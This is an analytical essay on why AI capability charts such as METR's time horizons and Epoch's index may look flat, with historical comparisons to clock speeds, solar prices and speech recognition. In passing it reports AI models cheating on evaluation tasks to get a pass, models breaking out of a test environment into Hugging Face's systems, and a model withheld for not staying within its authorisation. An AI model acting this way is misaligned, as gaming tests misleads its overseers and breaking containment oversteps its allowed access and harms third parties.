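OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the measurement problem worse in June. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated by seeking a pass without doing the task as intended. The lowest figure is no better than Opus 4.6's in February, while 71 hours would mean the horizon had doubled about two and a half times since then. The same runs are therefore consistent with either a plateau or a leap. METR did not regard any of the three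 figures as robust, and it published no robust new horizon for months afterwards.

Kinniment and colleagues added the longer tasks on 20 November, in an update known as TH2. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

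These figures fit the old trend line well. If Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours in early February and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a frontier model in early September should have reached about 46 hours, which is close to a work week. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the 131 days that METR found in January for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024. The gap on the chart in the summer of 2026 was probably a failure of measurement, not a pause in the underlying trend. The match is only approximate because the two suites contain different tasks.

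### How often benchmarks run out

These two cases are not unusual. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) covers 60 language-model benchmarks taken from major developers' technical reports, and counts a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. Nearly half were saturated by this definition, which doesn't require scores near 100%, so a benchmark stuck at 80% can qualify.

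The researchers described each benchmark by 14 properties, including how its questions were written and whether the answers were public, and checked which properties were associated with saturation. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. Benchmarks assembled by experts lasted better than those assembled by crowdsourced workers, but keeping the test data private made no visible difference. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to be the main reason benchmarks saturate, even if they mattered for SWE-bench Verified. More often, it seems, models become good enough to answer the questions correctly.

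With a base rate near one half, a reader who sees a single benchmark go flat should suspect the benchmark early. That suspicion is a reason to look for more evidence, but it doesn't settle any particular case.

### When the excuse fails

Whenever a score stops rising, someone can say that the test's remaining questions are faulty or too few, and they can say the same when a harder test also goes flat. Because this explanation can excuse any plateau, it is useful only if its supporters state in advance what would count against it.

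Flat scores on a new test with ample headroom would be strong evidence of a real pause. Suppose the best model scores 30% on a sound test of 500 questions, with difficulties spread around the level of current models. If ability is still rising by one logit every six months, the best score should be about 54% six months later. That 24-point difference is nearly eight times its standard error, treating the two results as independent, so a flat line would be very hard to attribute to the test. If the best score started at 95%, the same progress would add only three points, which is less than three standard errors, and an error of a few points in the estimated share of faulty questions could hide it.

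A test has headroom only if its unsolved tasks are of suitable difficulty, so a low score isn't enough. Scores can stay at 10% through years of progress if the other 90% of the tasks are far too hard for the models. The test's makers can check for this by timing people on the tasks, or by seeing whether stronger models already beat weaker ones on the harder part. Anyone tracking a trend should also choose the test before knowing how its results will look, because repeatedly switching to whichever benchmark is still rising would hide any slowdown.

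Auditing the failures is quicker than building a new test. If OpenAI had found that nearly all of the 138 problems it audited were sound, the bunching of scores near 80% would have looked like a real limit on what models could do. Such a limit could still explain the failures on the 56 problems where OpenAI reported no flaw.

A third check is to keep the old tasks but require a higher success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the worry that Mythos Preview had broken METR's chart a red herring, since the suite has plenty of headroom at 80% success and more at 95%. He is right about 80%, where Opus 4.6's horizon was only a little over an hour, far shorter than the suite's longest tasks. A flat series of 80% horizons would therefore be real evidence that reliability was improving more slowly.

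If 6% of tasks at every length are impossible to pass, no model can reach a 95% success rate at any length, so no model has a 95% horizon. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because they would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. It does find very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

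## Reporting: what is published, withheld or no longer updated

A trend chart stays flat if the best results never reach it, even when the test still has plenty of hard tasks left. A company may withhold its strongest model, an evaluator may test it months late, or an agency may stop updating a series. The rules for which scores count can also change.

Withholding results flattens a chart only while the gap between the best published result and the best existing one grows as fast as the best existing result improves. If the gap stays constant, the public line is lower than the private one but just as steep. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, hiding all progress for six months means withholding seven more points at the end than at the start. A frontier series also takes the best result from any company, so one cautious company can't flatten it for long if a rival is close behind.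 Withholding can therefore plausibly explain a few flat months, but it is a poor explanation for several flat years.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

The best evidence on unreleased models comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. METR also held about 15 interviews with staff, according to the newsletter writer thezvi, who quotes the report at length.

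Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne writes that this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a line in two pieces and compares the slopes.

METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies the model) gave an earlier estimate of about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of them by codename and reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

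Since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval, the two ratios hardly differ statistically. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the curve. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's trend line at 50% success, and on it or slightly below at 80%. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by forecastingaifutures, then described Claude Mythos Preview as a large jump but allowed that it might be an outlier. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress, but he argues that the internal models rule this out.

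The table shows why the newest models matter so much. In it, the old rate is one unit a month, and the step is just large enough for the two accounts to agree after six months.

| Months after October 2025 | Old rate throughout | One step in month 6, otherwise the old rate | 1.9 times the old rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 14.4 | 17.1 |
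| 12 | 12.0 | 17.4 | 22.8 |

After month 6 the two accounts diverge slowly, differing by 2.7 units at month 9 and 5.4 at month 12. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training in months 9 to 12, where the difference is largest. The slope ratio alone would not distinguish the two accounts, because a single jump can produce a ratio of 1.5 even if the pace is the same before and after it. A straight line from the October starting point through the "one step" column rises by about 1.5 units a month.

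Anthropic's public trend line rose throughout, so the absence of the missing models did not create a plateau, though it may have hidden an acceleration. It also left several months of the company's progress out of the public record, enough to change how people read its trend.

METR estimates that the pace of growth rose by a factor of 1.9, but it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% faster than measured in those years, the factor falls to about 1.5. The index also mostly covers tasks that are easy to check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the speed-up may not extend to messier work, and that members of METR's team disagreed among themselves. Infobae notes that METR also thinks the figure could prove too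 low if AI takes over more of the research.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

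METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with private data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This suggests that Anthropic had not been exaggerating, although it was also about to offer its shares to the public and so had a reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress.

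### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026. The first interruption followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and into systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that it might be the company's last major release for a while.

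In late September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. At about the same time, OpenAI halted training of some of its most advanced models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Either decision leaves the same gap on a chart of public releases.

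The gap ended on 17 November, after 75 days, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work. On both tests, it cost less than a third as much as the earlier model, an improvement that a chart of scores alone would not show.

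According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model at the "High" level for AI self-improvement. After using the model, he thought it was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

The new release shows that OpenAI's progress had not ended when its own line went flat. It is much weaker evidence of how far the pause had slowed the company, because a gain over GPT-6 Astra could date from before or after the pause. The ECI is also too imprecise to settle this easily. At 14 points a year, 75 days of normal progress would add about 2.9 points. If all progress had stopped for eight weeks of that period, slightly longer than the training halt can have lasted, the gain would have been about 0.7 points. The difference is about two points, while Epoch AI's 90% intervals for single models are about six points wide.

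A longer run of releases would help show whether OpenAI made up the lost time. If it did, its later models should return to the old trend line, and if not, they should follow a parallel line about two points lower. Even if measurement errors were independent and the old line were known exactly, it would take about three models to detect a shift of that size. The two-week pause in August would have lowered the line by half a point at most, which is too little to detect on such a chart.

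### Models tested late or not at all

Even a released model may be missing from a chart because nobody has tested it yet. METR launches six runs of every task, about 1,000 in all, and then checks them for cheating. With repeated runs and manual review, this usually takes at least one or two weeks, and often longer. The table compares dates from METR's update log with release dates. The release dates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 come from Buntz (2025), *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, and the other two come from Epoch AI.

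| Model | Release | METR's result | Delay in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |

On 3 February, METR's published results showed no new record since Claude Opus 4.5, released 71 days earlier, because they did not yet include GPT-5.2. That model had come out 17 days after Opus 4.5. METR added it the next day, and its longer time horizon removed the apparent plateau.

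The recent end of a chart with reporting delays is always likely to look too flat. The four delays average 43 days. If records arrive every 52 days, as on the ECI, a chart with that delay is missing about 0.8 records (43/52) on average. The delay isn't inevitable, since METR posted its result for o3 on the day the model came out.

Some models never appear on a trend chart. METR warns readers not to treat its results as "a complete record of the most capable models" and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.5, had set an ECI record in April.

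METR publishes an estimate only when the model is public and METR considers the figure reliable. Near the ceiling of a task suite, the strongest models are the most likely to fail the second condition, which helps explain why METR had months without a robust figure in 2026. A frontier series tracks only the strongest models, so omitting one can flatten it.

### Which scores count

On 3 September 2026 GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI agent in unfamiliar games without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness (the software that runs a model through the test) and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that both runs used the same model. The adapter let the model keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next, while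 the Standard harness removed that reasoning after every move.

Suppose a later model scores 85% under the Standard harness. A chart that already shows 99.9% as the record will stay flat, and the new model will look worse than Astra. A chart that uses only Standard scores will rise by 22 points. A chart that switches from Standard to adapter scores on the day of Astra's release will jump by 37 points without any change in the model. The adapter scores also leave almost no room for a later model to set a record.

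The Standard harness makes it possible to compare models from different companies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers have no access to the adapter. But the Standard harness could understate progress if newer models gain more than older ones from keeping their reasoning. Its scores might then level off while the models people use, which do keep their reasoning, continue to improve. It would be safer to plot scores from the two harnesses separately and run older models under both where possible.

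Counting unreleased models can also create a plateau. In December 2024 OpenAI presented a preview of o3 that reached nearly 80% on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported that the preview still led by a wide margin in August 2025, with Grok 4 at about 68% and GPT-5 at 65.7%. The preview cost far more to run than either model, and the version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released scored lower. The record was flat for eight months if the preview is included, but among released models Grok 4 had just set a new one.

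Smaller differences in conditions can also affect who holds a record. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, but Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which Fable used a fallback model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Business Standard gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 59.3%. If that is the same measure, GPT-6.2 Astra had about 64.5% and Fable 59%. Counting the nine excluded tasks as complete failures would lower Fable's score to about 55%, and counting them as complete successes would raise it to about 62%. Astra would therefore still lead, by anywhere from 2.5 to 10 points.

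### The sequencing-cost chart that stopped in 2022

One of the best-known trend charts outside AI stops in 2022. From September 2001 to May 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the cost of sequencing DNA at the centres it funded, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. Over those years the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from more than $95 million to $525, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. That is a factor of about 180,000, or one halving every 14 months on average.

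No further figures have followed, and the expected date of the next update keeps moving back. In July 2025, Our World in Data, which republishes the series in *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2025), expected an update in August. By September it expected one in October. A later copy gives December 2026, with data that still end in 2022. NHGRI's notes on its method explain what the costs include but not why the updates stopped.

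If no reason is given for ending the series, its end is not evidence that costs stopped falling, though a chart can make it look that way. Software that carries the last value forward will draw a flat line at $525 from 2022 to the present. Even if the line ends in 2022, a reader may mistake the last point for the current price.

Other figures suggest that costs kept falling. DataHub reports that Illumina, a maker of sequencing machines, reached $200 per genome a year after the series ended. At the average pace of the previous two decades, a fall from $525 to $200 would have taken about 20 months. But the figures may not be comparable. NHGRI says its figure includes labour, administration, supplies and the cost of equipment spread over three years. A manufacturer's price may leave some of those out, so joining the two could exaggerate the fall.

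On a forum for sequencing specialists, xyzzy123 mistook a gap in this series for its end, writing that the institute was no longer updating its page and had apparently run out of room on the graph. The same user later reported new entries and "finally a sizable drop". The series also contains a real reversal. Grant reported in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* that the cost rose between April and October 2012, for the first time since the records began. The institute measured that rise, so unlike the gap in updates, it was evidence about costs.

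NHGRI's two graphs also show how a definition can flatten a line. One gives the cost per megabase, a million letters of DNA. The other gives the cost per genome:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

Coverage is the number of times a laboratory reads each stretch of DNA to get a reliable result. The institute assumed 6 readings for the older machines, which read long pieces, and 30 for newer Illumina machines, which read short ones. A laboratory that changed machines and cut its cost per megabase to a fifth would therefore have seen no change in its cost per genome, and both graphs would be correct.

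### What an outsider can check

Plotting models by the date they finished training, when that date is available, removes the effect of changing release delays. If capability rises by r points for each month of training dates, and the delay before release grows by g months over each of those months, then

slope by release date = r / (1 + g)

If the delay between training and release is constant, g = 0 and the slope is unchanged. If the delay grows from two months to five over half a year of training dates, g is 0.5 and the slope by release date falls by a third, although the models are improving as fast as before. When the delay shrinks again, the slope by release date is steeper than the true one. The delay can last months, as it did when OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and waited to release it. METR's dates for Anthropic's internal models allow a rough correction for changes in the delay,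 but companies don't always give such dates.

Another check is to list every major release since the last record and mark whether the evaluator has tested it. On 3 February 2026, this list would have shown that GPT-5.2 was missing from METR's chart, which would have removed most of the reason for concern. The most recent part of a chart should count as provisional for at least as long as the usual testing delay. Saved copies of a chart show how often earlier flat stretches disappeared once late results came in.

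According to thezvi, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A long series could show improvement between releases, but outsiders would still depend on the company to include its latest models.

None of these checks shows how many results are withheld. McCandlish acknowledges that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies. People can therefore use hidden models, like faulty tests, to explain away any plateau.

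Outsiders can still estimate how much progress the companies would have to be hiding. Model 2 had finished training at least three months before METR's report appeared, so a few months of hidden progress at one company is realistic. If the ECI stayed flat for two years while the underlying trend continued, the hidden progress would be about 28 points, roughly the distance from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.2 Pro. Every company able to set a record would have to withhold models that good while competing for the same customers.

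## A real slowdown: technologies that stopped or paused, and the case for AI

Sometimes a line goes flat because progress has slowed or stopped. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s and never returned to their old trend. Solar module prices and speech recognition error rates also stalled for years, but both later started falling again. People at the time could learn a good deal about why each line was flat, but much less about how long it would stay flat.

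### Clock speeds after 2004

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. Intel's first Pentium chips ran at up to 66 MHz in March 1993, and a Pentium 4 reached 3.06 GHz in November 2002. That is a 46-fold rise, or one doubling every 21 months. Two years later Intel's fastest chip ran at 3.8 GHz, whereas the earlier trend would have led to about 6.8 GHz. Intel had announced a 4 GHz version but cancelled it. In March 2024 Intel launched a desktop chip that reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts, so its top clock speed had still not doubled in nearly 20 years.

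The cause was heat. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

power = N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors that switch, C the capacitance of each one (how much charge it takes to switch it), V the voltage and f the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor s. C falls by s, V² falls by s², and f can rise by s, so each transistor uses 1/s² as much power. Since s² as many transistors fit into the same area, the heat per square centimetre stays the same. For about three decades chips became faster and denser without getting much hotter for their size.

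This only works while the voltage keeps falling. A transistor turns on above a certain threshold voltage, and a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold. But each 60 to 100 millivolt cut in the threshold increases the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off about tenfold. By the mid-2000s leakage was wasting so much power that engineers could not lower the supply voltage much below one volt. With V fixed, a shrink that also raises the clock speed leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so the heat per square centimetre rises by s², which means it doubles with every generation of chips at the usual s of about 1.4.

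Transistors kept shrinking. The first Pentium 4 had 42 million of them, the 2004 version had 125 million, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only with work that can be split up. The speed at which a chip runs a single program kept growing, but more slowly, from about 50% a year until 2003 to a little over 20% a year for the rest of the decade and less after that. A chart of clock speeds showed a nearly complete plateau, while a chart of transistor counts showed none.

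An observer in 2005 could have known why the clock-speed line was flat and that it would probably stay flat. The 60-millivolt figure is a physical minimum for ordinary transistors at room temperature, so better manufacturing could not lower it. Patrick Gelsinger of Intel had warned publicly in 2001 that chips would give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor by 2005 if existing trends continued. Intel knew about the limit but misjudged when it would matter, having expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10 GHz.

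### Solar prices during the silicon shortage

Solar modules had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year since 1980. Then the average price in the United States rose from about $3.00 per watt in 2004 to $3.50 in 2006, and it was still $3.49 in 2008.

Most solar modules are made of highly purified silicon, and the industry had depended on plants that mainly served chipmakers. In 2004 Germany began paying generous guaranteed prices for solar electricity, demand jumped, and the plants could not keep up. Silicon cost about $30 per kilogram before the shortage and more than $400 on the open market in 2008. A module needed roughly 10 grams per watt, so its silicon would have cost 30 cents per watt at the old price and $4 at the peak, more than the whole module sold for. Manufacturers stayed in business because most bought silicon under long-term contracts at much lower prices.

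New silicon plants took two to three years to build. Many opened in 2008 and 2009, just as the financial crisis and a cut in Spanish subsidies reduced demand, and silicon fell below $100 per kilogram. The average module price was $1.96 in 2010, $1.15 in 2012 and $0.75 in 2013. Had it fallen by 10% every year from 2004, it would have been $1.97 in 2008 and $1.29 in 2012. By 2012, then, the price had made up all the lost ground. (These prices are not adjusted for inflation, which makes little difference over eight years.)

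In 2007 an observer could have looked up the price of silicon and read the announcements of new plants. First Solar also provided a rough control group, because it makes its modules from cadmium telluride, which needs no silicon. It cut its production cost from about $3 per watt in 2004 to just under $1 at the end of 2008, so solar technology in general was clearly still improving. The evidence suggested a pause of a few years, though it didn't show how far prices would fall afterwards.

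### Speech recognition before neural networks

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Telephone conversations between strangers are a hard test, because people interrupt each other and don't finish their sentences. Error rates on such calls fell sharply in the 1990s. In the early 2000s good systems still got about 15 to 25% of words wrong, depending on the test and the amount of training data, and for most of the decade they hardly improved. In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead in an essay, arguing that accuracy had levelled off in 2001.

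The next year Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft used a deep neural network in place of the part of the standard system that scores how well each short slice of audio matches the sounds of the language. With the same 309 hours of training speech, the error rate fell from 23.6% to 16.1% on one test and from 27.4% to 18.5% on another. Conventional systems had come close to the new figures, with 17.1% and 18.6%, but only by training on about 2,000 hours. A frontier series would have shown only a small step in 2011, although the new method needed less than a sixth of the data. By 2017 Microsoft and IBM were reporting error rates between 5 and 6%, about the same as those of professional transcribers.

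In 2010 people still did far better on the test than machines, so scores could still improve. Researchers were working hard on the standard method for small gains, and an observer could reasonably conclude that it was nearly exhausted. A possible replacement had appeared in late 2009, when researchers at the University of Toronto reported good results with deep neural networks on a small collection of read sentences. But people had tried neural networks for speech in the 1990s without displacing the standard method. Nothing in the error-rate chart distinguished 2010 from 2005, but a specialist who knew of the Toronto work might have given a breakthrough within a few years a fair chance.

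| Series | Earlier trend | Flat stretch | Cause | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock speeds | Doubled every 21 months | From about 2004 | Voltage could not fall further | Less than one doubling in 20 years |
| Solar module prices | Fell about 10% a year | 2004 to 2008 | Shortage of purified silicon | Fell by nearly 80% in five years |
| Speech error rates | Fell through the 1990s | Most of the 2000s | Standard method nearly exhausted | Reached 5 to 6% by 2017 |

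### S-curves

Growth that runs into a limit is often drawn as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The simplest version is logistic growth. If y is the quantity, L its limit and k its growth rate far below the limit, then

growth rate of y = k × (1 − y/L)

When y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and y grows exponentially. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero. The resulting curve is y = L × σ(k × (t − t₀)), with the same σ as in the formulas for test scores. At the inflection point, t₀, y is half of L and is gaining the most per month, although its percentage growth has been falling the whole time.

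The doubling time at any moment is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. The table assumes a doubling time of four months when y is far below the limit. The third column gives the time y takes to double from each point, which is longer than the doubling time at that moment because growth keeps slowing. The last column compares y with an exponential that had the same early path.

| Share of the limit reached | Doubling time at the current rate | Time the next doubling takes | Exponential is higher by |
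| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.0 months | 4.1 months | 1% |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 4.7 months | 11% |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 6.3 months | 33% |
| 50% | 8 months | Never happens | 100% |

At 10% of the limit, the doubling time has lengthened by less than two weeks, which nobody could detect on an AI chart, yet only about three more doublings are possible. Going from 10% to the inflection point at 50% takes just under 13 months, so the trend can look unchanged until about a year before that point.

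Past data are also of little help in estimating the limit. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 12 hours, and three forecasters agree on an early doubling time of four months but disagree about the limit.

| | Limit of 120 hours | Limit of 1,200 hours | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year ago | 1.6 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Today | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| In one year | 56 hours | 90 hours | 96 hours |
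| In two years | 105 hours | 471 hours | 768 hours |

The three histories differ by a few minutes, far less than METR's error on any single model. Even a year later, the lowest and highest forecasts are less than one doubling apart, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered almost four doublings. Combining several models would reduce the uncertainty, but a forecaster who wants to know L before the bend needs a source other than the curve. Test scores have a limit of 100%, but nobody knows of a comparable limit for the length of tasks.

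A bend in the time-horizon chart could also come from its scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, using one flexible curve for all models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Their method also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

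A model whose ability rises steadily would move quickly through the easy region and then seem to slow down. By Lee's figures, the frontier crossed most of this region between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of 40 minutes. Some of the fast growth in those years may have been an effect of the scale. Growth has stayed fast since then in the harder region, which makes a slowdown in 2025 or early 2026 less likely than the plain chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

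### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data already fitted an S-curve as well as an exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

where h is a model's 50% time horizon, d its release date and γ the limit. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. METR had also tried such a curve and had placed the inflection far in the future.

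The two groups got different answers partly because they measured errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing GPT-2 by a factor of two counts as much as missing GPT-5 by a factor of two. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizon itself. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds, so putting it at zero would add almost nothing to the total error, while a 20% miss on GPT-5's 137 minutes would add hundreds of thousands of times as much. The few models from late 2024 onwards therefore determine where the curve bends, and over such a short period a straight line, an exponential and the middle of an S-curve look much the same.

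The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as the size of the errors suggests, the sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. But the sigmoid has three adjustable parameters while the exponential has two, it was fitted to minimize this error, and both curves were scored on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are, not make their own.

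They also offer a reason why growth might look exponential without being so. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of two parts:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part represents what a language model can do without working through a problem at length, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. Each part follows its own S-curve. As the base part levels off, the reasoning part rises steeply, so the product keeps growing. In the fit, the base part's inflection falls on 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and the reasoning part's falls on 6 June 2026. On this account, AI will stay on its exponential path only with another breakthrough about as large as reasoning.

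The paper supports this with a theorem about a product of k S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each curve σ(x) grows at a rate of 1 − σ(x), which is about 1 far below the curve's limit and falls toward 0 as the curve levels off. With k = 2, the product grows at a rate of about 2 at first, about 1 after the first inflection and almost 0 after the second.

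A fixed set of S-curves that all start together would produce a trend that slows step by step, but METR's data show steady or accelerating growth. To match that growth, new components have to start as old ones level off, as reasoning does in the fitted model. The argument then depends on whether new components will keep arriving, which Ge and colleagues say can't be determined from the data.

### How the sigmoid did in 2026

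The prediction from the single S-curve was risky, and it turned out to be wrong. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point, so it should already have been past half the limit, and no later model should have been able to reach twice its level. But according to the METR figures in Lee's account, GPT-5 managed 3-hour tasks and Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, managed 12-hour tasks, which are four times as long.

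The Opus 4.6 result alone would not be enough, because its interval started at 5 hours and models scatter around any fitted curve. But METR then listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and estimated GPT-6 Astra at about a work week using its longer November task suite. Three models in a row scored well above twice GPT-5's level, by a growing margin.

The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and plateaus only after that. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview therefore don't count against it. Reasoning reaches half its maximum at the inflection on 6 June, so further gains from reasoning can't double the horizon again, and the base part has little growth left. If METR's original trend runs through GPT-5, it reaches about 7 hours in early July 2026. The plateau should then be below 14 hours, plus a little for the base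 part.

A work week is about three times that. The task suites differ, and METR's January suite had already raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by about a third, but a difference of that size would not close the gap. The ECI, which doesn't depend on METR's tasks, also reached new records in September, close to its old trend line. There was no sign of the predicted plateau by November. Supporters of the two-part model could move the second inflection to 2027 or add a third component, and the revised version would fit. The model would deserve more attention if they could say in advance what limits the reasoning part and how to measure how close that limit is.

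### Compute, money and power

A better argument for a coming slowdown is that AI companies have improved their models while using rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and no input can grow that fast forever.

Global AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, according to the title of an Epoch AI analysis on the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* That is growth of 3.3-fold per year. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, spending has to rise about 2.3-fold a year to sustain that growth, or about 70-fold in five years. An industry that now spends $500 billion a year would then be spending $35 trillion, nearly a third of the world's current annual output. Long before that, either growth in computing power has to slow or chips have to improve much faster.

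In 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated how a compute slowdown could affect time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms, and that better algorithms also come from spending compute on research. Horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, which under these assumptions implies that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute went from quadrupling to doubling every year, a horizon doubling time of four months would become eight. Using OpenAI's projection of its future compute, they found that one-month horizons at 80% reliability could arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

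Recent progress has not followed this rule. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in a year, while computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3. During its months inside Anthropic, METR found faster progress there without faster growth in training compute. The extra speed must come from something else, and its future depends on how long that source can last.

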